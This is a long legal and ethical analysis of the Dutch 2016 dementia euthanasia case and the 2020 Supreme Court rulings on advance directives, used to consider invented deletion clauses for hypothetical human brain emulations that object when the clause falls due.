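# Dutch rulings on advance euthanasia directives and the deletion of brain emulations that object

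## Deletion clauses, brain emulations and the Dutch law on written euthanasia requests

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, made from a scan and detailed enough to think and act as that person would. A deletion clause is a condition that the person signs before the scan, specifying when others must delete the emulation. Suppose that someone signs such a clause, but when it falls due the emulation asks its operators not to delete it. The emulation has the memories and way of thinking of the person who signed (the original), but its request contradicts her clear instruction.

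Dutch courts have dealt with a roughly similar conflict. In 2016 a doctor in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. She had signed an advance euthanasia directive, a written request for euthanasia that a person makes while capable, for a time when she can no longer ask. By the time the doctor acted on the request, she no longer understood it, and she moved as if to resist. Her movements were a possible present objection, meaning words or behaviour at the time of the act that appear to refuse what the person requested earlier. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the doctor's acquittal. Whether someone who carries out a deletion clause would be cleared by the same reasoning depends on what an emulation is, what the clause says, and what Dutch law permits.

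### Emulations and two invented clauses

Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described the basic method of brain emulation, reported in *Can software suffer?* (2014), as scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building a software model from the scan. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal process at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would find the memory trace or report that it had none.

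How seriously to take an objection depends partly on what produced it. A plea for survival from a model built from someone's diary is evidence of how the diarist wrote, whereas a good emulation's plea comes from the same kind of process that led the original person to sign the deletion clause.

No human brain emulation exists. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet captured every spike of every neuron in any organism's brain, although researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists now expect a human emulation eventually but think it is "likely a few decades away". The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain?* describes mapping every synapse in a human brain as far beyond what is technically and economically feasible today.

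Present methods of mapping a brain at the level of synapses destroy it. Laboratories fix the tissue chemically, remove the brain, and cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick. If human scanning worked the same way, the person scanned would be dead before her emulation first ran. Nobody could ask her what she had meant by a deletion clause, and she could not amend it in light of how the emulation turned out.

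The two clauses here are invented. The fixed-term clause reads: "Delete the emulation one year after it is first run, whatever it then says." The defect clause reads: "Delete the emulation if it is severely confused and cannot recognise my family, whatever it then says." A person might sign the first because she wants a successor to finish her work but dreads existing forever. The second expresses a reasonable fear of becoming a bad copy. Linssen and Koene, in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe making an emulation as a trade-off between better performance and the costs of collecting data and running the model, so an imperfect emulation could be the ordinary result of a limited budget. Zanichelli and colleagues also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a model can qualify as an emulation and still be inaccurate.

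The fixed-term clause takes effect on a set date, when the emulation may be as lucid as the woman who signed. The defect clause more closely resembles a dementia directive, because it takes effect only in a condition that might well leave the emulation unable to decide anything important.

### What existing agreements provide

Nobody yet offers human brain emulation, so the most relevant contracts are those for cryonics, the storage of dead people's bodies or heads at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. The *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership* of Alcor, a non-profit cryonics provider in Arizona, contain no deletion clause and do not mention brain scanning or emulation. They mention revival mainly to state that Alcor does not warrant that it will ever be able to revive anyone and cannot know how future laws will treat revival. They make no provision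 for a revived person who disagrees with what the member signed.

They do let a member change her mind before death, while she is still able to decide. She can cancel at any time by registered letter with two witnesses, who must declare under penalty of perjury that to the best of their knowledge she is mentally competent and under no undue influence. Members record their choices about their own preservation on Alcor's *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum*, and can change them at any time by completing a new one.

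After a member's death, however, Alcor may end her preservation at its sole discretion and "without regard for the Cryopreservation Member's stated preferences and conditions", except in cases of its own wilful misconduct. A member who added a deletion clause could not assume it was binding, because Alcor's providing the service does not count as accepting her changes unless an authorised officer has accepted them in a signed document. Alcor's discretion also covers frozen remains, whereas a deletion clause would apply to a running mind that could object.

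The *Ethics Framework* of the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit organisation that promotes whole brain emulation, addresses the problem more directly. Its introduction asks whether a functional emulation has moral status and who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing, and insists that these questions be answered before the technology matures. With a deletion clause, the original in effect answers the second question privately, by claiming that responsibility for herself in advance and in writing.

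### A crime with an exemption for doctors

Euthanasia is still a crime in the Netherlands. The Government of the Netherlands' *Is euthanasia allowed?* explains that Articles 293 and 294 of the Criminal Code prohibit ending a person's life at her request and assisting a suicide. The Termination of Life on Request and Assisted Suicide (Review Procedures) Act, in force since 2002, kept these prohibitions but made an exception only for doctors. A doctor who meets six due care criteria and reports the death is not punished. Unlawful termination of life on request carries up to twelve years in prison, or a fine.

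*Memorie van toelichting*, Jetten and Koekkoek's explanatory memorandum to a draft bill that would take doctors' euthanasia out of the Criminal Code, traces this structure to the case law of the 1980s and 1990s. Prosecuted doctors could then plead force majeure. The courts accepted that a doctor might be caught between the legal duty not to kill and the duty to help a patient who was asking for relief from unbearable and hopeless suffering. The Act turned that case law into statute. Jetten and Koekkoek consider the result a mistake of principle, because it treats careful doctors as people who commit an offence and then escape punishment, but their draft would keep the criteria unchanged. This origin matters for a deletion clause because the courts first excused Dutch doctors for a conflict of duties when faced with a suffering patient, and the patient's wish was only one part of that conflict.

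The criteria stand in Article 2(1) of the Act. In the English translation that the review committees publish, Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Wet toetsing levensbeëindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding*, they come to this:

1. The doctor is satisfied that the patient's request is voluntary and well considered.
2. The doctor is satisfied that the patient is suffering unbearably, without prospect of improvement.
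3. The doctor has told the patient about her situation and her prognosis.
4. Doctor and patient have concluded together that there is no reasonable alternative.
5. The doctor has consulted at least one independent colleague, who has seen the patient and given a written opinion on the four points above.
6. The doctor has carried out the euthanasia with due medical care.

Every case is reviewed afterwards by one of five regional committees, each with a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist, on the basis of the doctor's report and the file. According to their guide, the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *EuthanasieCode* (2026), the committees apply two standards. On the request, the suffering and the lack of an alternative, they ask whether the doctor could reasonably have reached the conviction that the Act requires. On the other points, they ask whether the doctor did what the Act requires.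 A finding against the doctor goes to the public prosecutor and the health inspectorate, which decide what to do next. Jetten and Koekkoek count six such findings among the 9,958 cases that doctors reported in 2024.

The criterion on the request presupposes decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand a choice, apply it to oneself, reason about it and express a decision. *Euthanasia in the Netherlands*, the English-language guide from the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie, describes a patient with capacity as one who can understand the relevant information about her situation and prognosis, consider the alternatives, and assess what her decision implies. Capacity is specific to each decision, so someone may be able to choose her lunch but unable to weigh a request to die. Neither fluent speech nor muddling its grandchildren's names would therefore be enough to show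 whether an emulation had the capacity to reject a deletion clause.

The patient must also be suffering, which a signed request cannot establish. Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie accept that what one patient can bear another cannot, but the particular patient's suffering must be palpable to the doctor handling the request. The Government of the Netherlands adds that the suffering must have a medical dimension, which rules out people who only regard their lives as complete. Neither invented clause mentions suffering, so the fixed-term clause would apply even to a happy emulation.

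Even when a case meets all six criteria, the patient has no right to euthanasia and the doctor has no duty to perform it. A doctor may refuse for religious or other reasons, and good professional practice requires only that he say so as early as possible, so that the patient can turn to someone else. A deletion clause differs because it orders the operator to act, whereas the Act only permits the doctor to do so. If the Dutch reasoning did carry over in full, it would show that an operator who deletes an objecting emulation may go unpunished, but not that an operator who declines has done anything wrong. Anyone who wanted to force the deletion would need another basis, such as contract law.

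### When a written request replaces a spoken one

An ordinary euthanasia request can be oral. Article 2(2) applies to patients aged sixteen or over who can no longer express their will but who made a written declaration requesting euthanasia while they could reasonably appraise their own interests. The doctor "may comply with this request", and the due care criteria apply "mutatis mutandis", meaning with any changes the different situation requires.

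*Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, a supplement that the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie issued after the Supreme Court's rulings of 2020, lists advanced dementia, aphasia (the loss of language through brain damage), reduced consciousness and palliative sedation as conditions in which a patient may no longer be able to express her will. The doctor may then treat the written directive as the patient's request, but this meets only one of the Act's six requirements. The doctor must still find that the patient is suffering unbearably now, rule out reasonable alternatives, and consult an independent colleague.

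Some of the criteria need adapting. A doctor cannot explain a prognosis to a woman who no longer follows the explanation, and cannot in any ordinary sense reach a conclusion "together with" her. The independent doctor would normally talk with the patient, preferably in private. If exceptional circumstances prevent this, the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie allow him to rely instead on the medical records, the directive and conversations with other people who know the case. Article 2(2) does not specify any of these adaptations or mention patients who seem to resist. Its condition that the patient can no longer express her will applies easily to a patient in a coma, but less easily to one who speaks, laughs and pushes things away but no longer grasps what euthanasia is. For *De wetsgeschiedenis van artikel 2, tweede lid*, the Ambtelijke werkgroep Schriftelijke wilsverklaring bij euthanasie,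 an official working group of two ministries and the Royal Dutch Medical Association, searched the parliamentary debates for guidance. The Supreme Court gave its own interpretation in 2020.

The Act leaves much of the burden on the person who writes the request. The Government of the Netherlands advises her to describe as specifically as possible the circumstances in which she would want to die, and to discuss the document with her doctor when she drafts or updates it. A deletion clause could be specific enough. Updating it is harder, because the person being scanned can last revise it before the scan, when neither she nor anyone else has experienced life as an emulation.

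### What kind of precedent a Dutch ruling could be

The Dutch regional euthanasia review committees (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie) test doctors' reports against the euthanasia Act, its legislative history and Supreme Court case law. They name four Supreme Court rulings whose norms supplement the Act: Schoonheim (1984), Chabot (1994), Brongersma (2002) and the 2020 ruling on advanced dementia.

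None of this Dutch law binds a court that has to rule on an emulation, in the Netherlands or elsewhere, because the Act deals with physicians and patients. A judge would first have to decide whether deleting an emulation ends a life. If the emulation is only software, its operators need no exemption from a law against killing, and the deletion clause is an instruction about property. If it is someone whose interests count, deleting it over its protest looks very much like a killing, and the operators need a justification. The Dutch rulings are relevant only in the second case, so the comparison has to assume that an emulation's interests count, even though its moral status is unsettled.

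A court's reasoning in one case can be applied to another, but it supports the same result only if the facts it depends on are present there too. Suppose a court excuses a surgeon who operated on an unconscious patient without asking her, because she could not answer and would have died while he waited. That reasoning would not excuse the same surgeon for performing the same operation, for the same illness, on a patient who is awake and says no.

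A deletion clause should be compared with the Dutch cases on the facts the Dutch reasoning relies on: whether the one who objects still has the capacity to decide, whether it suffers, who carries out the act and under whose scrutiny, and whether the one who signed and the one who objects are the same person. The last comparison is awkward because the woman in The Hague was one living human being from signing to death, yet by the end she no longer understood her own request. An emulation would have no bodily continuity with the original, but a good one would remember signing.

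## The 2016 case and the bodies that first judged it

The woman in The Hague began to forget things in 2007. Her mother and three of her brothers had developed dementia, and her mother had spent twelve years in an institution before she died. In September 2012 a geriatrician diagnosed Alzheimer's disease. The fullest record of what followed is *Beslissing in de zaak onder nummer C2018.352* (2019) by the Centraal Tuchtcollege voor de Gezondheidszorg (Central Disciplinary Board for Healthcare), which hears appeals about doctors' professional conduct. The decision reprints the facts that the lower, regional board had established.

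On 20 October 2012 the woman signed a euthanasia request and a refusal of treatment. She attached a handwritten dementia clause describing in her own words when she would want to die. In January 2013 the geriatrician wrote to her general practitioner (GP) that she was capable of deciding about euthanasia. On 13 January 2015 she signed a typed revision of the clause. Six days later she discussed it with the GP, who still considered her capable.

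### Two versions of the dementia clause

The two versions are almost identical but differ on when a doctor should act and on whose word. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, and Buijsen, in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, translated the phrases quoted here.

| Subject | October 2012 | January 2015 |
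| --- | --- | --- |
| When she wants to use her legal right to euthanasia | "when I am still somewhat competent" and can no longer live at home with her husband | "when I deem the time is right" |
| Nursing home | She definitely does not want to go into an institution for elderly people with dementia | The same |
| Farewell | She wants a dignified farewell to those close to her | The same, but she now wants it in good time |
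| Her mother | She saw her mother's twelve years in an institution, which traumatised her, and refuses to go through the same | The same |
| Closing sentence | She trusts that she may have voluntary euthanasia once her quality of life has reached the situation described | She trusts that euthanasia will follow "at my request" once her quality of life has become so poor |

The 2015 version no longer required her to be somewhat competent, which made it easier to apply once she had lost capacity. But it also dropped the plain statement that the time for euthanasia would come when she could not live at home, and referred instead to her judgement and request. By 2016 she could no longer make a considered request.

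Wijsbek and Nys offer a practical explanation for the change in wording. In January 2015 the Royal Dutch Medical Association still required a patient to confirm her wish before the doctor gave the drugs, and the geriatrician had told the woman so. If that is why she changed the wording, she was describing the procedure she expected and had no special wish to keep the final decision for herself. In December 2015 the association and two ministries published a guide under which this confirmation was not required, and the doctor who ended her life later said she would not have gone ahead without it. The dates are consistent with the explanation, but it comes from that doctor's own book about the case.

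Hughes (2020), in *Advance euthanasia directives and the Dutch prosecution*, raises the possibility that the text was not an advance directive, only a wish to have the chance to ask for euthanasia while the patient still had capacity. Buijsen thinks the change remains a mystery, partly because no court of appeal ever reviewed the facts.

The woman had added her clause to a printed form from the Dutch right-to-die society, NVVE. By signing the form, which included a standard sentence translated by Wijsbek and Nys, she fully accepted that a doctor might act on a request she might have changed her mind about "had I been fully conscious".

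The printed sentence is the closest her papers come to the words "whatever it then says" in the two invented deletion clauses, but it is narrower. In it, she accepted the risk that a lucid version of herself would have changed her mind about the request, but she did not tell the doctor to ignore her if she protested. Neither the review committee nor the disciplinary boards relied on the sentence in their reasons.

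### What she said in her last months

From July 2015 the woman slept badly, phoned people at night and did not always recognise her husband. She lost all decision-making capacity during that year. At home she often said she wanted to die, then a few minutes later said she did not want to die yet.

On 28 January 2016 the woman and her husband saw the GP, who described the conversation to the review committee (Regionale Toetsingscommissie Euthanasie, *Oordeel 2016-85*, 2016). The woman no longer knew what euthanasia was, and when the GP explained it she said that it went too far. When the GP told her that she might have to enter a nursing home, she answered, "OK, maybe then." The GP recalled then explaining that she would get an injection and not wake up, and the woman again thought that it went too far. The woman had never asked the GP to carry out euthanasia.

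Her husband could no longer cope, and on 3 March 2016 she moved into a nursing home. There he asked the doctor, Marinou Arends, a specialist in the care of the elderly, to act on the directive. The home assumed that new residents needed at least a month to settle, so Arends waited and observed the woman about three times a week, usually for an hour. Once she stayed for several hours after her evening shift.

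The woman had worked with children all her life, and she treated the other residents as if they were her pupils. When they disobeyed, she became furious, and she hit and bit the staff who stepped in. She was usually calm in the morning, but at night she searched the corridors for her husband, banging on doors.

The table lists what she said in 2016 about dying. Most entries come from the medical notes that the Centraal Tuchtcollege voor de Gezondheidszorg reprints.

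| Date in 2016 | Wanting to die | Not wanting to die, or not yet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 January, to the GP | Perhaps, if she had to enter a nursing home | Euthanasia went too far |
| 8 March, to Arends | | She wanted to go on living with dementia, and repeated several times that she did not want to die |
| 10 March, to Arends | Yes, if she became ill | "But not yet" |
| 29 March | Carers heard it about twenty times a day | Asked directly, she laughed it off: not yet, it was not that bad |
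| 2 April, on film | She said it at least twice, sometimes crying | |
| 9 April | They would do better to hang her from the door; she could not go on | |
| 22 April, the day she died | | She made plans to go out for a meal with her family |

Most of her statements that she wanted to die came unprompted and in distress. One carer told a team meeting that the woman always said it under stress. Her refusals mostly came when someone asked her directly. It is unclear whether the refusals were more considered. They were answers to a question, but she did not understand the word "euthanasia" and may have been calmer when people sat down to talk to her.

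Accounts differ on which doctor heard the woman say that euthanasia went too far. The review committee and the disciplinary boards place the remark in the GP's consulting room in January. Wijsbek and Nys write that Arends herself asked the woman three times whether she should help her die, and that the woman looked bewildered, said this would be going too far, and never said yes. If they are right, she gave that answer to the doctor who later ended her life. The committee, however, recorded that the woman and Arends had never discussed euthanasia. The GP's own testimony about the January conversation supports the committee's version, though similar exchanges could have taken place in both settings.

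Arends told the committee that she did not treat either kind of statement as a decision. She believed the woman lived in the moment and had no insight into her illness. If the woman said she wanted to die, Arends took it as a sign that she was suffering just then.

Two independent doctors visited in April and judged that the case met all the due care criteria. The first, a psychiatrist, thought the woman sensed her situation but could no longer put it into words. The second, a retired internist, found her cheerful and content and at first doubted that her suffering was unbearable. The films and the scenes when her husband left after his visits changed the internist's mind. The GP was less certain. She could not tell whether the restlessness and crying amounted to suffering, and thought the woman had suffered less once her mind began to fail faster.

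The committee accepted Arends's conclusion that the suffering as a whole was unbearable, and added that suffering need not be unbearable every minute of the day. The regional board recorded that nobody in its proceedings disputed the suffering, although Hughes later questioned whether it was unbearable, given the woman's remarks and her better moments.

### The morning of 22 April

At ten o'clock the woman's husband, daughter and son-in-law had coffee with her in her room. Arends had put 15 milligrams of the sedative midazolam, sold as Dormicum, in the woman's cup. The family knew about the sedative, but the woman did not, and nobody had told her that she was going to die that morning.

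Arends later told the review committee that she had wanted to avoid a struggle. She said the woman took no medicines and would have asked questions about the sedative and refused it. Arends also thought it pointless to ask a woman without capacity whether she wanted euthanasia, and feared the question would only upset her.

After 45 minutes the woman was still awake, so Arends injected another 10 milligrams under her skin. About half an hour later the woman was only partly conscious. An ambulance nurse then needed about 15 minutes and more than one attempt to insert a drip, and at one point the woman made a small movement as if to pull back. When Arends began to inject thiopental, the drug that induces the coma, the woman tried to sit up. Family members held her or laid her back, and Arends quickly gave the rest of the dose, followed by a muscle relaxant. Seven minutes later Arends confirmed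 that the woman was dead.

Accounts differ on who held her and how firmly. According to the Regionale Toetsingscommissie Euthanasie, the family helped to hold her. The boards' statement of facts records only that her family laid her back. Wijsbek and Nys name only the son-in-law and say he did it gently. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, write that the family restrained her for the rest of the procedure.

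Arends also described the movement in more than one way. She wrote in her report that the woman woke and physically resisted. She told the committee that she could equally have called it a fright reaction to the drug, which can cause dizziness. At the same hearing, she said the woman had looked at the drip with frightened eyes and tried to draw back her hands, but had not tried to knock the doctor's hands away. Wijsbek and Nys report that Arends interpreted the movement as a reflex and that an anaesthetist later agreed with her.

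A reflex would not show what the woman wanted, but a frightened attempt to get away from a needle would at least show that she did not want the needle, even if she had no idea what it was for. Arends told the committee that it had not occurred to her at the time that the woman might be refusing euthanasia. Arends had made her decision after long deliberation and did not want to get cold feet. She said she would have continued even if the woman had said at that moment "I do not want to die".

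### From reprimand to acquittal

The review committee concluded that Arends had met four of the six due care criteria, but not those requiring a voluntary and well-considered request and due medical care in carrying out the euthanasia. The Health and Youth Care Inspectorate then brought a disciplinary complaint, and in July 2018 the regional board in The Hague reprimanded her. On 19 March 2019 the Central Disciplinary Board agreed that she had fallen short on the same two criteria but reduced the reprimand to a warning, the lightest measure available. It gave her credit for observing the woman over a long period and consulting many colleagues, none of whom had objected.

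The Public Prosecution Service charged the doctor with ending a life on request and, in the alternative, with murder. According to Buijsen, the prosecutors argued that the "express and serious desire" in the Criminal Code meant the same as the "voluntary and well-considered request" in the euthanasia Act. If the woman had made no valid request under the Act, the killing would probably be murder. The prosecutors nevertheless asked for no punishment. The headline of their English statement, *doctor in euthanasia case found guilty, but no sanction imposed* (Openbaar Ministerie, 2019), refers to that demand, not to a ruling.

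On 11 September 2019 the District Court of The Hague cleared Arends. It treated the two phrases as separate tests. A court must first establish whether the doctor acted on the patient's express and serious desire, and only then whether the doctor met the due care criteria. A doctor who failed the criterion on the request would therefore not automatically be guilty of murder. The court found that the woman had expressed such a desire in her directive and that Arends had met all six criteria.

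*Arts die euthanasie uitvoerde bij dementerende vrouw is ontslagen van alle rechtsvervolging* (2019), a note on the judgment by the law firm VBK, reports that the court held the act proven but not punishable, because the doctors' exemption covered Arends. English accounts call the result an acquittal, which is less exact.

### Whether the directive was clear enough

The Regionale Toetsingscommissie Euthanasie found two incompatible readings of the 2015 clause. Either the woman meant to ask for euthanasia herself when the time came, or she meant the directive to serve as her request once she lived in a nursing home. The committee admitted that the directive seemed to serve no purpose if she had to ask. But because death is irreversible, it chose the safer reading, that she would ask herself. Under that reading, Article 2(2), the provision on written requests, did not apply.

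The regional board was stricter still, holding that a directive must not be open to more than one reading and that, in principle, there was no room for interpretation. It accepted that the woman could have removed the doubt by showing clearly and persistently, shortly before the euthanasia, that she wanted to die, but it found her statements too changeable.

On appeal, the Centraal Tuchtcollege voor de Gezondheidszorg was more lenient. It reasoned that patients write these directives without legal help, so a doctor has to interpret them and should consider the patient's behaviour and her family's views. It found Arends's reading understandable and quite possibly what the woman had meant. But it held that the directive could still be read in two ways after Arends had considered all this, and that with that much doubt she should not have performed euthanasia.

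The District Court found the same wording clear enough in the context of the woman's other statements. Asscher and van de Vathorst report that she had repeatedly told her GP, the geriatrician, her husband and her daughter that she wanted euthanasia if she had to enter a nursing home. In the court's view, she might have preferred to choose the moment herself while she still could, but that did not cancel the request. If only she could choose the moment, the court reasoned, the directive would merely have been notice of a later request, and the evidence showed that she had intended more than that. On the day of the verdict, Jacob Kohnstamm, who chaired the review committees, accepted in Nieuwsuur's *Toetsingscommissies euthanasie gaan meer naar de context kijken* (2019) that the committees had to look at a patient's history as well as the literal text.

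Hughes warns that this kind of evidence depends on memory, and that a patient could put anything she can clarify in conversation into a better document. In this case, for example, the GP told the committee that the woman had asked in writing for euthanasia when she no longer recognised her family, depended on care and had to enter a nursing home. Neither version of the dementia clause mentions recognising anyone. The GP may have been thinking of something the woman had said aloud, or may have misremembered.

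The fixed-term clause would have satisfied even the regional board on this point, because it names a date and doesn't require the emulation to request anything. The defect clause would be less likely to satisfy the board, because somebody would have to decide what counts as "severely confused".

### Whether the doctor had to ask

The regional board held that Arends still had a duty at least to try to talk to the woman about ending her life and about the sedative, despite her incapacity. The right to decide about one's own life does not, in principle, disappear with dementia. The board cited ordinary medical treatment law and the rules on compulsory treatment, under which a doctor first asks the patient's permission in a way that suits her understanding. The woman might have refused, and the board accepted that a refusal would sometimes, but not always, have meant giving up the plan.

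The Central Disciplinary Board upheld this, though it wrote that such a conversation with a fully incapable patient seems to make little sense and serve no reasonable purpose. It held that Arends should still have attempted one, because the attempt would have added to the care with which she acted.

The prosecution also argued that a doctor must verify a written request for as long as an incapable patient can still say coherently whether she wants to live or die. According to Buijsen, the District Court found no such duty in law. It reasoned that a patient without capacity cannot meaningfully confirm her request, and that the directive would lose its purpose if she had to. The court knew that doctors were expected to try to verify the request under the medical profession's guidelines, but it considered those guidelines stricter than the Act.

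Some of the disagreement therefore arose because the bodies applied different rules. The boards judged Arends by professional standards, including the guidelines, while the criminal court judged her by the statute, so the same conduct could fall short of good practice without being a crime.

### How much her words counted

The regional board upheld the complaint about Arends's statement that she would have continued even if the woman had said no. It wrote that people with dementia keep the right to refuse euthanasia, and that even a clear directive is not enough if the patient later says or does something that conflicts with it. Nobody asked the woman on the morning she died, so Arends's remark was hypothetical. Still, it shows that she treated the directive as if it contained the words "whatever I then say", which the woman had never written.

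By contrast, the District Court stressed that the woman could not understand her illness, death or euthanasia. Hughes, relying on Asscher and van de Vathorst's account of the judgment, found no sign that the court had addressed "not yet" or "going too far". Wijsbek and Nys think her answers could not settle anything either way, because she did not understand the concept of euthanasia or even recognise herself in the mirror.

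That is a good reason not to treat "not yet" as a decision to withdraw the request, but the words could still be evidence of how she felt. The Regionale Toetsingscommissie Euthanasie inferred from "it is not that bad yet" that her suffering was not weighing heavily on her at those moments, before concluding that it was unbearable overall. Arends likewise took "I want to die" as a sign of distress. A person who can no longer make a valid choice about dying may still give reliable information about the suffering that the Act requires.

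### The sedative and the movement

The review committee most harshly criticized how Arends carried out the euthanasia. It found that she had crossed a line by secretly giving the woman a sedative to keep her from physically resisting. When the woman still reacted to the drip and the injection, the committee said, Arends should have stopped to consider what the reaction meant instead of continuing while others held her. It reasoned that someone who cannot decide about euthanasia may still be able to decide whether she wants a needle in her arm. It also said that doctors must always avoid coercion, and even the appearance of it.

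The disciplinary boards did not accept the committee's view of the movement. The regional board could not rule out that it was purely physical or a fright reaction, so it rejected that part of the complaint, and the Central Board agreed. Both boards faulted Arends for not trying to tell the woman about the sedative. The regional board added that the directive did not specify how a doctor should carry out the euthanasia, and so gave Arends no guidance for the last stage.

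The Central Board thought it reasonable for a doctor to give a sedative in a way that does not make the patient restless, and it did not condemn sedation itself. The District Court went further and thought that sedating a patient with such advanced dementia beforehand could be the best way to spare her distress, because she cannot understand what is about to happen.

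## What the Supreme Court decided in April 2020

The Public Prosecution Service disagreed with the District Court but did not appeal, so the judgment clearing Arends became final. Pijnakker's (2022) Leiden thesis on euthanasia and dementia, *In vertrouwen*, reports that the Service wanted to spare Arends and the woman's family. The prosecutors still wanted answers to the legal questions, so they asked the Procurator General, a senior law officer at the Supreme Court, to bring an appeal "in the interest of the law". In such an appeal, the Court decides what the law means and whether the lower court applied it correctly, but its ruling has no legal consequences for the parties.

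The Procurator General, Jos Silvis, brought two such appeals on 17 December 2019, because a criminal court had cleared Arends and a disciplinary board had warned her for the same conduct. The appeals gave the Court its first opportunity to interpret the euthanasia Act since 2002, according to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation* (2019). Doctors also needed an answer because they no longer knew whether to follow the Act or their profession's stricter standard, which required that they still be able to communicate with the patient to some extent. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that prosecutors would put on hold other pending euthanasia cases that raised the same questions.

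The Court gave both judgments on 21 April 2020. In the criminal case (ECLI:NL:HR:2020:712) it found no error in the District Court's judgment and dismissed the appeal. In the disciplinary case (ECLI:NL:HR:2020:713) it set aside the Central Disciplinary Board's decision.

Neither judgment changed Arends's legal position. The warning remained in force because the lower decision "continues to apply to the parties", according to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020). The chair of the Central Board pointed this out at the time. Pijnakker considers the chair formally right, but thinks the warning no longer had a substantive basis. Buijsen mistakenly writes that the Court quashed the sanction, and Asscher and van de Vathorst make the same mistake in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*, writing that it nullified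 the warning. The review committee's finding against Arends also stands, because the Supreme Court has no power to overturn it.

### The rule step by step

The Court began from Article 2(2), the provision on written requests. That provision does not distinguish between the possible causes of a patient's inability to express her will, and the parliamentary papers show that legislators had dementia in mind as one of them. A doctor may therefore act on a written request from a patient with advanced dementia. The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) published an English summary of the conditions. The ministers of health and justice described them more fully in a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2020). In order, they are:

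1. The doctor must establish that the patient can no longer form and express a will about ending her life. Until then, a written request can at most support or clarify what she asks for now.
2. The patient must have made the request while capable. It must ask specifically for euthanasia in a state where advanced dementia prevents her from expressing her will.
3. The doctor must work out what she meant, using the circumstances as well as the wording.
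4. Her present state must match the one she described.
5. The doctor must watch for contraindications, which are signs in her words or behaviour that speak against carrying out the request, and must decide whether they rule it out.
6. She must be suffering unbearably now, with no prospect of improvement.
7. Two independent doctors, not one, should assess the case beforehand.
8. When carrying out the euthanasia, the doctor must allow for irrational or unpredictable behaviour, which can be a reason to give medication first.

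The second condition has an extra requirement for patients without unbearable physical suffering. As Buijsen explains, their request must make clear that they would regard advanced dementia as unbearable in itself. A directive that said only "euthanasia if I become demented" might therefore not meet it.

On the third condition, the Court rejected the strict view that a directive must have only one possible reading. Pijnakker reports that a contradiction can still defeat a request if it concerns something essential, but not if it affects a part of the document that is irrelevant to the patient's present situation, or if the request allows only one sensible interpretation. The woman's papers passed this test because, in the Court's view, she had clearly chosen the move to a nursing home as the moment for euthanasia, and her failure to ask for it while she still could did not make the directive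 less explicit.

The Court faulted the Central Board for leaving no room to interpret the request. This criticism fits the regional board better, because the Central Board had accepted that doctors must interpret advance directives but thought this one could still be read in two ways.

The Court confirmed that describing future suffering in the directive is not enough to meet the sixth condition. Asscher and van de Vathorst distinguish three kinds of suffering in the judgment: physical suffering from another illness, physical suffering from the dementia, and suffering from the state dementia has put the patient in. The third kind is the hardest to assess. The patient must have described that state as unbearable in her directive and must also show by her behaviour or words that she is suffering in it. They conclude that patients who appear content or happy cannot qualify.

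The Court also settled whether Arends should have tried to talk to the woman about her death. A doctor must try to communicate meaningfully with the patient about her situation, as far as her condition allows. Once this is clearly impossible, the doctor need not keep trying or ask whether she wants to live or die. The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie, which had found against Arends, adopted this position in their 2020 supplement. They added that discussing when and how the euthanasia will happen could be pointless for such a patient and might agitate her.

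The extra independent doctor is a safeguard because a patient who cannot explain herself is easier to misjudge. The committees want this doctor to be an expert, such as a geriatrician, who gives an opinion on the patient's capacity, her suffering and any reasonable alternatives. One consultant with the right expertise can be enough if visits from two would burden the patient too much.

The Court told criminal courts to be cautious in judging medical conduct, because the review committees assess these cases first. It also agreed with the District Court that a doctor who does not meet the criterion on the patient's request is not automatically guilty of murder.

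The ministers told parliament that the ruling set no new norm and confirmed existing practice. The SGP disagreed, and its MP Roelof Bisschop complained in the Tweede Kamer that the rules for ending older people's lives were repeatedly being widened. The statute had not changed, but a doctor who had followed the profession's stricter standard could now rely on the Supreme Court's ruling when acting without the patient's confirmation.

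### Three roles for an objection

Under the Court's rule, if a patient with a clear directive says, "I do not want to die," the effect of her statement depends on whether she can still make a decision about euthanasia when she says it.

If a patient changes her mind while she still has capacity, she has withdrawn her request. She needs no form or witness, and can make the change clear orally or in some other way. According to Asscher and van de Vathorst, euthanasia is then ruled out even after she loses capacity, and even if she later suffers exactly as described in the directive, because there is no longer a request. The ministers advise doctors to look for signs of such a withdrawal, particularly when the directive is old.

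If she has already lost capacity, the same sentence is evidence about her condition. According to Buijsen's account of the Court's holding, a doctor may not take what she says now as "automatically" expressing a will to withdraw or change the request. To withdraw a request, a person has to know what she asked for. A woman who no longer knows what euthanasia is may sincerely say that she wants to live and not be referring to her written request.

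The doctor still has to take seriously what the patient says now. For example, a woman may have written in her directive that she would find life in a nursing home unbearable because she would be frightened and lost there. If she now lives in one, sings with the other residents, sleeps well and tells visitors that she likes it, she still cannot revoke the directive. But the doctor may not carry it out, because what she says and does shows that the situation she feared has not arisen.

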